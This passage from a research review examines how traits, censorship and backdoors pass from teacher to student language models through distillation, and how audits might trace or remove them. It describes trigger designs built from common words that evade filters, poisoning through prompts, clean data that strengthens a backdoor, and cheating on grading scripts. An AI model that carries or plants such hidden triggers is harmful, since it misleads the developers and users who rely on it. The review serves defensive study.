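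CTGT's student may also have learned little that was specific to its teacher, DeepSeek. A version of GPT-OSS that received hints about its mistakes and trained on its own corrected continuations did as well on the finance test as the version trained on DeepSeek's continuations. If the student could learn the intended skill without DeepSeek, it's less surprising that it didn't pick up DeepSeek's censorship.

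The two studies also measured censorship differently. Conmy counted denied facts, while CTGT's judges scored censorship more broadly. CTGT's measure is better at separating censorship from general weakness because it uses matched questions. But the difference in measures can't explain the result by itself, since CTGT's test easily detected the teacher's censorship.

The language of the questions could also matter. Conmy found that another Chinese model, MiniMax M3, is surprisingly honest in English but censors far more in simplified Chinese. A student that looks uncensored in English might still censor in another language.

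Training GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's answers to Conmy's general prompts would help separate these explanations, as would training the Llama base model on Qwen's answers to finance questions. For now, CTGT's result is good evidence about distilling a narrow skill into a finished model, but weak evidence about using a censored model to teach a new assistant how to behave.

Nobody seems to have repeated either censorship experiment independently, but there is newer evidence on transfer between model families. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used a teacher made from Qwen 3.5 9B that favoured gambles and sometimes invented justifications for choosing them. Training on its answers passed this habit to Google's Gemma 4 12B and a small Llama-based model, as well as to Qwen itself.

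The student could pick up the habit even when the training data contained only dilemmas in which both options were allowed. But the data included the teacher's reasoning, where a reader could presumably see its preference for gambles. The student therefore more likely generalised from visible behaviour than picked up a hidden trace.

### What filters may miss

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that traits planted deliberately by researchers have also passed from one model family to another despite filtering. Conmy questions such results because the filters may remove direct mentions of a subject but leave associations with it. Conmy cites work by Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia suggesting that a dataset from a teacher with a preference for the United Kingdom might still favour rain, or fish and chips. If so, the data has a readable meaning that the filter missed.

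Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, provide evidence for this. They used a program that turns a text into a vector, $\phi$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For a dataset $D$ of prompts $q$ and answers $a$, they calculated how the answers differ on average from a clean model's answers to the same prompts:

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}\left(\phi(a) - \phi(a_{\text{clean}}(q))\right).$$

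They then found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to this average and checked whether any related to the planted subject. When they had clean answers from the same teacher, a related term appeared for 97% of the traits that were present and 7% of the absent ones. When they didn't know the teacher and had to use clean answers from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%.

A simpler version based on single words shows what these traces look like. The words closest to GPT-4.1's answers with a planted fondness for the United Kingdom included "telly", "bloke" and "chap". For a fondness for Catholicism, they included "compassion" and "dignity". The words also differ between teachers, and Gemma's version of the United Kingdom dataset was closest to words such as "Antiques" and "Vintage".

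Jürß and Liò argue that the signal is a slight tendency spread over the whole dataset, because a filter had already removed direct references. A judge that reads one answer at a time could therefore miss it even if it understood every word. This supports Conmy's doubt but does not prove that the associations cause the transfer, since other traces in the same data might be the cause.

Their method has limits as a defence. It finds a general subject more reliably than an exact one, and it can't distinguish praise from criticism. Each dataset contained one planted trait and no ordinary data. The method might find nothing useful for a trait such as low mood or blackmail, which is a way of behaving with no single subject.

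### Tracing a trait to its training data

The main difficulty in tracing a trait is knowing which part of the training data to change. The Gemini researchers found the link between roleplay and blackmail by training on different parts of a dataset and noticing that one part with a large effect contained a lot of roleplay. Conmy doubts that AI systems can easily automate this kind of search if each trait depends on a different, loosely related habit.

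In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda presented GradDiff, a method for identifying a planted trait without knowing in advance what it is. They tested it on the datasets of Draganov and colleagues. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, gives some of the results. When the planted trait was fondness for the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin, the method's labels were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, respectively. These are readable themes, as would be expected if Conmy's doubt is justified.

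Barlark's summary also describes an experiment on removing a trait the researchers already know about. Replacing the 1% of examples picked out by a second method cut the student's mentions of the planted subject from 63% to 31%, while replacing a random 1% left the rate at 61%. This causal evidence suggests that a small part of the data is responsible for much of the effect.

The setting was unusually easy because Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student, and every planted example had a clean version for comparison. Barlark reports that the methods were expensive and that early attempts in more realistic settings failed.

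*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) takes a different approach, which looks for the trait in the changes that training makes to the student. It assumes that the developer has several datasets from the same teacher. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change to the student from dataset $j$, and $\bar\Delta$ the average over all $m$ datasets. The method estimates the direction of the trait as

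$$\tilde u = S^{-1}\bar\Delta, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^\top.$$

The matrix $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets, so the formula gives more weight to directions in which the changes are similar. If the average change is 1 in each of two directions, but the variance between datasets is 0.01 in the first and 1 in the second, the estimate gives the first direction 100 times as much weight. The idea is that the student picks up the teacher's trait whatever the task, while the other changes depend on the task.

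A developer can then exaggerate the change in this direction until the student starts mentioning the trait in answers to unrelated questions, which reveals what the trait is. A smaller adjustment can remove the trait. The method identifies the trait but not the examples the student learned it from. It could also pick up anything else that the datasets share, such as the teacher's writing style.

Tests of tracing methods need strong controls. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) showed this for reinforcement learning. Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small Qwen model, then tried to find the training attempts that had taught it. Ranking the training steps only by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, did more than four times as well as chance. On two of three seeds, it matched or beat the best method designed to find the behaviour.

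## Backdoored teachers and their students

Ordinary tests revealed low mood, blackmail and censorship in student models, but such tests may miss a backdoor because the unwanted behaviour appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. To inherit a backdoor, a student has to learn both the behaviour and its trigger, and normal distillation data may contain neither. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found different rates of backdoor inheritance, largely because they used different triggers, training data and scoring methods.

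### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate is how often a model shows the unwanted behaviour when the prompt contains the trigger. The false trigger rate is how often it does so when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. A working backdoor needs a high attack success rate and a low false trigger rate. A student that answers half of all harmful requests, with or without the trigger, has no backdoor, because both rates are 50%.

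Even a clear gap between these rates doesn't prove that a model recognises the trigger, since it may react to any odd string. The selectivity measure of Sumit and colleagues tests for this:

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j.$$

Here $A$ is the refusal rate when the request contains the trigger "tq", and $C_j$ is the rate when the $j$-th of the six other strings is in the same place.

Qwen teachers trained with the trigger "tq" at random places in the request refused 96% of requests containing it and 51% of requests containing another meaningless string. Their selectivity, the difference between the two rates, was 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of −0.03. The students refused 12% of requests with no added string, but the higher rate with "tq" is not evidence of a faint backdoor, because the trigger increased refusals no more than the other strings did.

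### Triggers that the training data never contains

De Muri and colleagues started with six Llama 2 models that had been backdoored with existing methods, so that a trigger makes each model comply with harmful requests. They distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 chat model by training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. They then tested teachers and students on 300 harmful requests.

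When the trigger was present, the teachers complied with between 10% and 93% of requests, while the students complied with less than 6%. The trigger did not raise the student's compliance rate for three of the six backdoors, and it raised the rate by at most three percentage points for the others. Five of the teachers had fairly weak backdoors, with success rates below 40%, so their students provide only weak evidence about whether backdoors transfer. But the sixth teacher complied with 93.3% of triggered requests, and its student complied with only 2.0%.

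The likely reason is that attackers usually choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident. These triggers hardly ever occur in Alpaca. This fits the theorem behind the owl experiment, since a backdoor that has no effect on the distillation prompts gives the student nothing to match.

De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from several words that are each common in distillation data but rarely occur together, so the teacher's written answers look normal. But each word on its own slightly raises the teacher's probability of the unwanted behaviour, and the student learns to match that rise.

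Suppose 1,000 prompts each contain one of the words, and the word raises the teacher's probability of starting a bad answer from 0.1% to 0.4%. If the teacher wrote an answer to each prompt, about four would be bad instead of one, and a filter would probably catch them. In logit distillation, all 1,000 prompts push the student in the same direction, and the filter has no bad answer to remove.

An experiment on the data supports this explanation. De Muri and colleagues removed every prompt that contained any of the words, then put these prompts back in stages. The more they put back, the more of the backdoor passed to the student. Most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one of the words, which are by far the most common.

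With these triggers, attacks on the students succeeded up to about 60% of the time. A trigger chosen for one dataset often worked with another, because most English text shares the same common words. The table gives results for three pairs of models, with all rates in percent. In the second kind of backdoor, the model answers in French when the trigger is present.

| Teacher → student | Harmful answers, no trigger | Harmful answers, trigger | French answers, no trigger | French answers, trigger |
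|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3 | 63.3 | 1.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | 5.1 | 25.3 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 21.1 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 68.6 |

The French results are convincing because the students almost never answered in French without the trigger, but did so about half the time or more with it. The results for harmful answers are mixed. The Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, so most of the 63.3% reflects a general loss of safety. A developer would notice a student this unsafe in ordinary testing, and a backdoor is meant to go unnoticed. The trigger made no difference to the Mistral student.

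### Training on text or on probabilities

De Muri and colleagues distilled only by matching probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues compared this method with training on the teacher's text, using teachers that refused almost every request containing the trigger. They tried both methods on two sets of prompts, one of requests to continue a list of numbers and one of ordinary questions from Dolly, a public collection. No training example contained both the full trigger and a refusal.

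The table gives the percentage of triggered requests that students refused, according to a judge model. The first four rows are for a trigger made of common words, in the style of De Muri and colleagues. The last row is an average over this trigger and three others.

| Student | Before distillation | Text, number lists | Text, ordinary questions | Probabilities, number lists | Probabilities, ordinary questions |
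|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 4B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 56.5 |
| Average over students and four triggers | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 9.9 | 31.0 |

Training on text passed on almost nothing, even to students that started from the same weights as the teacher, while matching the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions passed on a great deal. The text was identical in both cases, so the extra information must have come from the probabilities. However, the range from 19% to 85.5% applies only to the most successful trigger. For the other three triggers, each a single unusual word or number, the same method gave between 6.5% and 46%.

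None of these students produced the exact refusal sentence the teacher had learned. They refused in their own words and sometimes invented a reason. One student, when asked for the best countries to visit with the trigger "19152" inserted in the prompt, replied that it could not list countries for that year. Such refusals would be hard to spot in an audit because they look like sensible reactions to a typo.

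Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts with clean ones but didn't test prompts with other stray words inserted. Their common-word trigger often makes a request ungrammatical, and many students replied that they did not understand the question. The original models answered the same garbled requests, so distillation did change how the models respond. But the students may have learned to refuse garbled requests in general, in which case their selectivity for the trigger would be low.

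Scoring also matters when comparing studies. Sumit and colleagues trained some students to match the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, using data with no triggered prompts, and found selectivity within 0.004 of zero in all three model families. They counted a refusal only if it began with the teacher's exact words. Every student in the study by Mansurov and colleagues would also score zero by that standard, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

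Training on the teacher's text may also have had an effect too weak to change the answers. Mansurov and colleagues measured how likely each model was to write the teacher's refusal sentence after a triggered prompt. Averaged over the triggers, the typical probability per token for Gemma 4B was about 4% before distillation, 25% after training on the teacher's text and 56% after matching the teacher's probabilities on the same questions. The backdoor experiment had no clean-teacher control, so some of the increase may come from training on ordinary answers.

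Dubiński and colleagues passed a conditional behaviour through number lists. They trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on number lists alone. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's names. The rate was 20.2% for women's names that the teacher had not trained on, so the student had learned something about the category, not only a list of words.

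Dubiński and colleagues also passed on the behaviour through text alone, but this took 4.5 million number lists. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000, so their failure doesn't show that text cannot carry a backdoor. In an earlier, smaller test, described in the forum post *can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, the students picked up a preference for owls but not its trigger, so they liked owls whether or not the trigger was present.

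### Does knowledge of a test pass more easily?

Mansurov and colleagues contrast backdoors with knowledge of a benchmark. They report that this knowledge passed to students in all four ways, including through text containing only numbers. They attribute the difference to the fact that learning a benchmark changes the teacher's outputs almost everywhere, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present. This explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from a very short test.

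GPQA Diamond, the part of GPQA they used to test students, has 198 questions. For a model that gets 28% of them right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{198}} \approx 0.032,$$

or about three percentage points. For the difference between two models it is about 4.5 points if their mistakes are independent, and less if they tend to miss the same questions. Students trained on number lists gained 3.2 points on average. The smaller Qwen student gained seven correct answers this way, but it also gained four from a clean teacher's lists.

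GPQA scores improved in 15 of the 16 combinations of student and method, which is more persuasive than any single score. But every student answered the same 198 questions, so the 16 results are not independent. Also, only one of the four students had a clean-teacher control.

The small Qwen students of the test-trained and clean teachers differed by nearly nine points on ARC-Challenge, or about four standard errors on a test of 1,172 questions. For Gemma, the changes were less than one point. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma was already close to its ceiling. A simpler explanation is that Gemma's teacher scored 89.4% before training on ARC and 88.6% after, so it had no gain to pass on.

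What the Qwen student learned is less certain. The teacher was trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, in the same format as the test. The student may have become better at this format, for instance by becoming less biased towards one letter, without learning any science. A teacher trained on a different multiple-choice test would be a useful control.

An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows that a student can learn the format of its teacher's answers without the skill behind them. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network as four numbers, then trained a student on the teacher's text about unrelated subjects. The student's answers were in the right format every time, up from 0.1% of the time before training, but its numbers were no better than a constant guess. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities did learn part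 of the function.

Their letter-counting experiment gives better evidence that a skill can pass through unrelated text. A student trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 general instructions counted correctly 44.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions. With 3,300 test questions and three training runs, this gap is far too large to be noise. The broad contrast Mansurov and colleagues draw is therefore probably right, though their GPQA scores do little to support it.

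### Backdoors learned from the prompts

In the experiments described so far, the student's training data did not contain the trigger. In the main experiment by Sumit and colleagues, 5% of the prompts contained it, as might happen if an attacker influenced a website where a developer collects prompts. The backdoored teacher answered all the prompts. The table gives the percentage of requests that teachers and students refused, averaged over three training seeds.

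| Model family | Place of "tq" in training | Teacher, "tq" | Teacher, other strings | Student, "tq" | Student, other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Random | 96 | 51 | 16 | 19 |
| Qwen | End | 100 | 99 | 95 | 44 |
| Llama | Random | 100 | 38 | 47 | 28 |
| Llama | End | 100 | 71 | 97 | 6 |
| Gemma | Random | 100 | 14 | 79 | 26 |
| Gemma | End | 100 | 13 | 97 | 17 |

When the trigger appeared at random places, every student was less selective than its teacher. The Qwen student failed to learn the backdoor. The Gemma student learned it but also refused more often on the other strings, so its backdoor was broader than the teacher's.

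When the trigger was at the end, the Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teacher refused after almost any two-letter ending. Its student still refused after "tq" but refused half as often as the teacher after other endings. The attack success rate does not show this difference, because it was at least 95% for both the teacher and the student.

With the trigger at the end, Gemma students trained without a teacher were nearly as selective as the distilled ones (0.771 against 0.805), and the same was true in Llama. This helps explain these results, because the poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor by themselves. Checking the teacher for backdoors would therefore not have protected a developer.

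A trigger placed at random in the request was harder to learn without a teacher. Llama students had a selectivity of 0.030 without a teacher and 0.190 with one, and Gemma students had 0.098 and 0.537. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a trigger at the end of the request always appears in the same context, so 150 examples give a consistent signal, while a trigger inside the request appears in 150 different contexts.

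When the trigger came at the end, Qwen students trained only on the teacher's text refused 62% of triggered requests, compared with about 10% for students without a teacher and 95% for students that also matched the teacher's probabilities. Text alone passed on most of the backdoor here but almost none of it in the study by Mansurov and colleagues, whose training prompts did not contain the trigger. Whether training on text is safer than matching probabilities therefore depends on whether the training prompts contain the trigger.

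The prompts also determined where the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end still refused 44% to 89% of the time, depending on the seed, when it appeared inside the request. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of the time when it appeared there, but at least 85% of the time when it was at the end. Students trained without a teacher also responded to the trigger mainly at the end. A tester who put the trigger only inside the request would wrongly conclude that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

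These results cover one short string, one refusal sentence and students of at most about one billion parameters. When the trigger was an appended sentence instead, Qwen students kept refusing after it but also refused more often after other sentences. A 5% share of poisoned examples is also high for a real dataset. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. A larger dataset with the same 150 poisoned examples might therefore give a similar result.

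### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. If the number of poisoned examples is what matters, the clean data should have made little difference. Their harmful example involves inoculation prompting, in which developers insert an instruction to misbehave into the bad training examples, hoping the model will link the bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it.

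Researchers trained a small Qwen model on examples of cheating at low-stakes tasks, each with an instruction that only passing the grading script mattered. When they asked the model general questions under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. They then replaced 80% of the training examples with the untrained model's answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary prompt. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.7% under the instruction and was 4.5% under the ordinary prompt.

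These figures come from three runs per mixture. Clarke and colleagues scored each run at its worst point in training, so the figures are somewhat higher than the rates at the end. The comparison is still fair because they scored all the mixtures the same way.

The effect was much larger in an experiment with number lists. A teacher instructed to answer in German wrote the poisoned lists, and each of its prompts mentioned a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. After Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists that the original model wrote for users with other names or none, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training does not explain the result. The effect disappeared when the researchers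 removed the names from the prompts.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). Let $u$ be how strongly the student links the trait to the task, and $v$ how strongly it links the trait to the trigger. The following loss leads to their formula:

$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2.$$

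The first term penalises any failure of the two links to account for the trait in the $n_p$ poisoned examples. The $n_c$ clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they penalise $u$. The number $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the student's tendency to stay close to the original model. The task is a much larger part of each example than one name, so a small change in how the student treats the task is enough to fit the data, which makes $a$ much smaller than $c$.

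Setting the derivatives to zero gives the strength of the link to the trigger:

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

In the illustration, $a$ is 50 and $c$ is 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $v$ is about 0.03, because the student links German almost entirely to number lists, and an ordinary conversation with Michael contains none. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task ($q = 1$), $v$ rises to about 0.76, because the clean lists show that the task does not require German, so only the name can explain the difference.

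The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data won't strengthen the effect, since $q$ is then zero. Most of the results match this. In the number experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero. In the cheating experiment, maths problems didn't strengthen the effect, but general instructions still raised misalignment to 9.7%, perhaps because they resemble the original tasks more closely.

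Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the close match to the observed 0% and 72% isn't evidence for the model. The formula also predicts that poisoned examples alone can never pass on much of the trait, but Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones.

The effect does not require shared starting weights, since it also appeared in an image classifier that had no teacher. The researchers put a white patch on some training pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched pictures of other digits as 7. The rate rose to 60.5% when the training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch.

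A student could acquire a backdoor through distillation without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one student on the outputs of several specialised teachers. If only one of these teachers has an unwanted trait, its subject could act as the trigger, and the student might show the trait only when asked about that subject. Clarke and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

### What an audit has to compare

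An audit of only the teacher or only the training data can miss a backdoor in the student. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing both models on the same requests with the trigger, with similar strings, and with nothing added. They also recommend testing the trigger in more than one position, and training a student on the same prompts without the teacher to see whether replacing the teacher would help or the prompts themselves are the problem.

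The audit has to train its student on the complete mixture of data. A developer who tested the cheating examples separately would have measured 6.7% misalignment and might have approved them. The audit also has to use the same distillation method the developer will use, because a backdoor that barely passes through a teacher's text may pass through its probabilities. Scoring should include a check for the exact target sentence and a judge's reading of the answer, since students often express an inherited refusal in new words.

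All of these tests assume that the auditor knows the trigger or at least suspects what it is. The researchers knew it because they had planted it. A developer who downloads a teacher from a stranger usually doesn't, and none of these studies offers a way to find an unknown trigger. The developer can still reduce the risk by training on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities and by choosing prompts that an attacker is unlikely to have influenced. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing templates and tags that reveal an example's source, so that they cannot become triggers, but they have not tested this. Some researchers have proposed distilling from a clean teacher to remove backdoors.

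## Safety behaviour in the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Distillation can also make a student model lose safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack. Much of the evidence comes from six small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released in January 2025. Anyone can download them, so several groups have compared them with similar models that were not trained on R1's outputs. The distilled models are often less safe, but how much less depends on the test, the language and the comparison model.

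### How DeepSeek made the small models

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, only the largest of the six students began as a finished chat model. It was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The other five began as pretrained base models from the Llama and Qwen families, including two Qwen models specialised in mathematics.

DeepSeek fine-tuned all six models on 804,745 examples. About 178,000 were general, such as creative writing, open-ended questions and roleplay, and the rest covered mathematics, code, science and logic. The general examples made up 22% of the total but only about 6% of the text, because they were much shorter. DeepSeek does not mention refusals in its description of them.

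The models usually called students of R1 were trained on data produced before R1 was finished. DeepSeek trained R1 in stages. After a first round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, DeepSeek had the model write the reasoning examples and kept the correct ones. The general examples came largely from the data for its chat model V3. After fine-tuning on both sets, DeepSeek ran a second round of reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers. A separate model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, supplied the safety rewards.

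The students' training examples therefore predate R1's safety training stage. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied two of the students and found no documented safety training for either.

Even the finished R1 is not especially safe. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 risky questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for V3. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3.

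### Weaker refusals in English

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the 70-billion-parameter student with Llama 3.3 70B. This is a good comparison because the student started from that model. They gave both models unsafe requests and had GPT-4o judge the responses. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, with the finished R1 for reference.

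| Test | Prompts | Llama 3.3 70B | Student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break safety policies | 5,694 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Running harmful code | 500 | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing conversations | 200 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation made the model less safe in every safety test. The distilled model did score worse on these four, but not all of the gaps are convincing. The gap on cyberattacks is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the phishing result rests on eight conversations in which Llama never attacked. The drop on harmful code is far too large to be noise.

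In their two tests of deliberate attacks, the student resisted jailbreaks better than Llama but was more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text the model is working on. Jailbreaks succeeded 82.1% of the time against Llama and 74.6% against the student, while prompt injection succeeded 25.1% of the time against Llama and 39.0% against the student. Results also varied by subject in the test of safety policies, where the student was more than 20 points less safe on security risks but 11 points safer on hate speech and toxicity.

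The student complied fully with 94.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, slightly less than Llama's 96.8%, so it did not become less safe simply by answering everything. When both models gave an unsafe answer, the student's was usually more detailed and more useful to the person asking, a difference that a count of unsafe answers does not measure.

### Fewer harmful answers in Chinese

A Chinese-language study from March 2025 seems to contradict these results. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six students with multiple-choice questions, which measured whether a model could identify risky content, and open questions, which measured how it responded to risky requests. On average, the students identified slightly less of the risky content than the chat models used for comparison (74.00% against 76.17%),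 but they gave fewer harmful answers to the open questions (3.13% against 5.58%).

The table breaks these averages down by model. The counts in the last two columns assume a set of 463 open questions, which fits the published percentages.

| Model family and size | Risks identified, chat model (%) | Risks identified, student (%) | Harmful answers, chat model | Harmful answers, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
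| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 51.5 | 54.4 | 73 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 70.0 | 66.5 | 33 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 | 76.5 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.6 | 81.9 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.7 | 82.1 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.4 | 82.6 | 32 | 16 |

Both averages can be right because the two tests measure different abilities. A model can fail to recognise a risk in a multiple-choice question and still say nothing harmful in response to an open question about it. It can also answer a risky question harmlessly without refusing. The students refused 59.4% of the open questions and answered 3.1% harmfully, so they seem to have answered more than a third without refusing or saying anything harmful.

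The average for harmful answers also obscures differences between models. The total fell by 68, from 155 to 87, and the two mathematics models accounted for 59 of that drop. Their chat versions had done badly, which left plenty of room to improve. Harmful answers increased from zero to six for the 14B student and from zero to four for the 32B student. All six students were worse than the chat models at identifying discriminatory content, and the 7B model's score on that task fell from 61.5% to 36.1%.

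Zhang and colleagues also treat the chat models as the students' starting points, but according to DeepSeek, only the 70B student started from a chat model. For the other five, the study compares related base models that were trained in different ways. This shows which version is safer, but not what distillation removed.

The 70B student is therefore the most informative case, and its results differ between languages. In Chinese it refused slightly more often than Llama (55.1% against 52.5%) and gave half as many harmful answers. In English it was less safe than the same Llama model on four tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama's pretraining data contained little Chinese and that the distillation data improved the student's understanding of Chinese questions. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different questions and judging rules, which could explain the difference.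 Testing both models on one set of questions in both languages would show whether the difference comes from the language or from the tests.

### Measurements from 2026

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models, including several of R1's students. They compared a newer student, which DeepSeek released in May 2025, with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They used an attack that adds encouraging text, written as if the model had already decided to help. The attacker can put this text at the end of the user's request or at the start of the model's response.

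The newer student gave fewer unsafe responses than Qwen3 8B when the attack text was at the end of the request (9.0% versus 16.1%) and about as many when it was at the start of the response (37.3% versus 36.5%). Qwen3 8B is itself a distilled model, so the comparison provides little evidence about distillation in general.

On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack placed at the end of the request succeeded 58.6% of the time against the 70B student, compared with 7.9% against Llama. Some of this gap may come from comparing the student with the wrong version of Llama, because Li and colleagues name Llama 3.1 as its starting point, while DeepSeek names Llama 3.3.

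Li and colleagues report that distillation helped two of the five students they discuss resist attacks in the request, made little difference to two others, and badly weakened the 70B model. They conclude that distilling reasoning causes a systematic loss of safety, but their results are more mixed than that.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop, with the robustness score falling from 56.9 to 2.6 between models with the same base architecture. The paper attributes this to distillation on fixed text without an on-policy phase to correct the student's mistakes. The score measures whether a model can still classify sentences correctly after small, misleading changes to them, not whether it refuses requests. Guessing would normally score far above 2.6 on such tasks, so part of the drop may come from answers in the wrong format.

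### Three possible causes

A model distilled from R1 might be less safe because R1 itself was unsafe, because fine-tuning erased the model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests, or because long reasoning changes whether it refuses. These causes can act together, and they need different remedies, since a safer teacher would help only with the first.

Some of the results are consistent with the students picking up unsafe behaviour from R1. On harmful code, the 70B student was much closer to R1 than to Llama. The Chinese results show a similar pattern. The averages that Zhang and colleagues give with and without R1 imply that R1 gave about three harmful answers to the 463 questions. Five of the six students were closer to that number than the chat models were. If all the students moved toward the same teacher, that would explain why the worst models improved while the best got slightly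 worse.

The English test of safety policies doesn't fit this pattern, since the student was less safe than both Llama and R1. However, the student's reasoning examples came from an earlier version of R1 that hadn't yet gone through the safety stage. DeepSeek reports safety results only for the finished model, so the actual teacher may have been less safe than the finished R1.

None of these studies ran the obvious control, which is to train the same Llama model on the same problems with solutions from a safer teacher. The results of *Imprinting* suggest that R1's attitudes to harm could have passed to its students even through training data made up of mathematics and code.

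Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removed some of Llama's refusal behaviour. They cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety even when the user intends no harm. This explanation fits the 70B student, which started from a chat model, but not the other five, which started from base models without chat training.

To test whether fine-tuning alone reduces safety, researchers could have Llama write its own solutions to the same problems and then train it on the correct ones. No other model would be involved, so any loss of safety would have to come from the fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues used a similar control in their finance experiment. Nobody seems to have used one to study refusals in R1's students.

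Researchers have come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning because some models can answer with or without it, which allows a comparison using the same weights. Li and colleagues tested four such models on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, without the encouraging text. The table gives the percentage of unsafe results.

| Model | Answer without reasoning | Final answer after reasoning | Reasoning or final answer |
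|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8.8 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.0 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 6.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Average | 9.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 |

Reasoning made the final answers less safe in the three Qwen models and safer in GLM. On average, most of the increase in unsafe output was in the reasoning itself, which Li and colleagues score even if the model then refuses. Studies that score only the final answer will therefore find a smaller effect.

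Li and colleagues also report that distillation weakened safety in R1's students whether or not they reasoned before answering. If so, reasoning during the test cannot be the only cause. The 70B student would be the best one on which to run all three controls together, because only its starting model had chat refusals that distillation could weaken.

### How one sentence can decide a refusal

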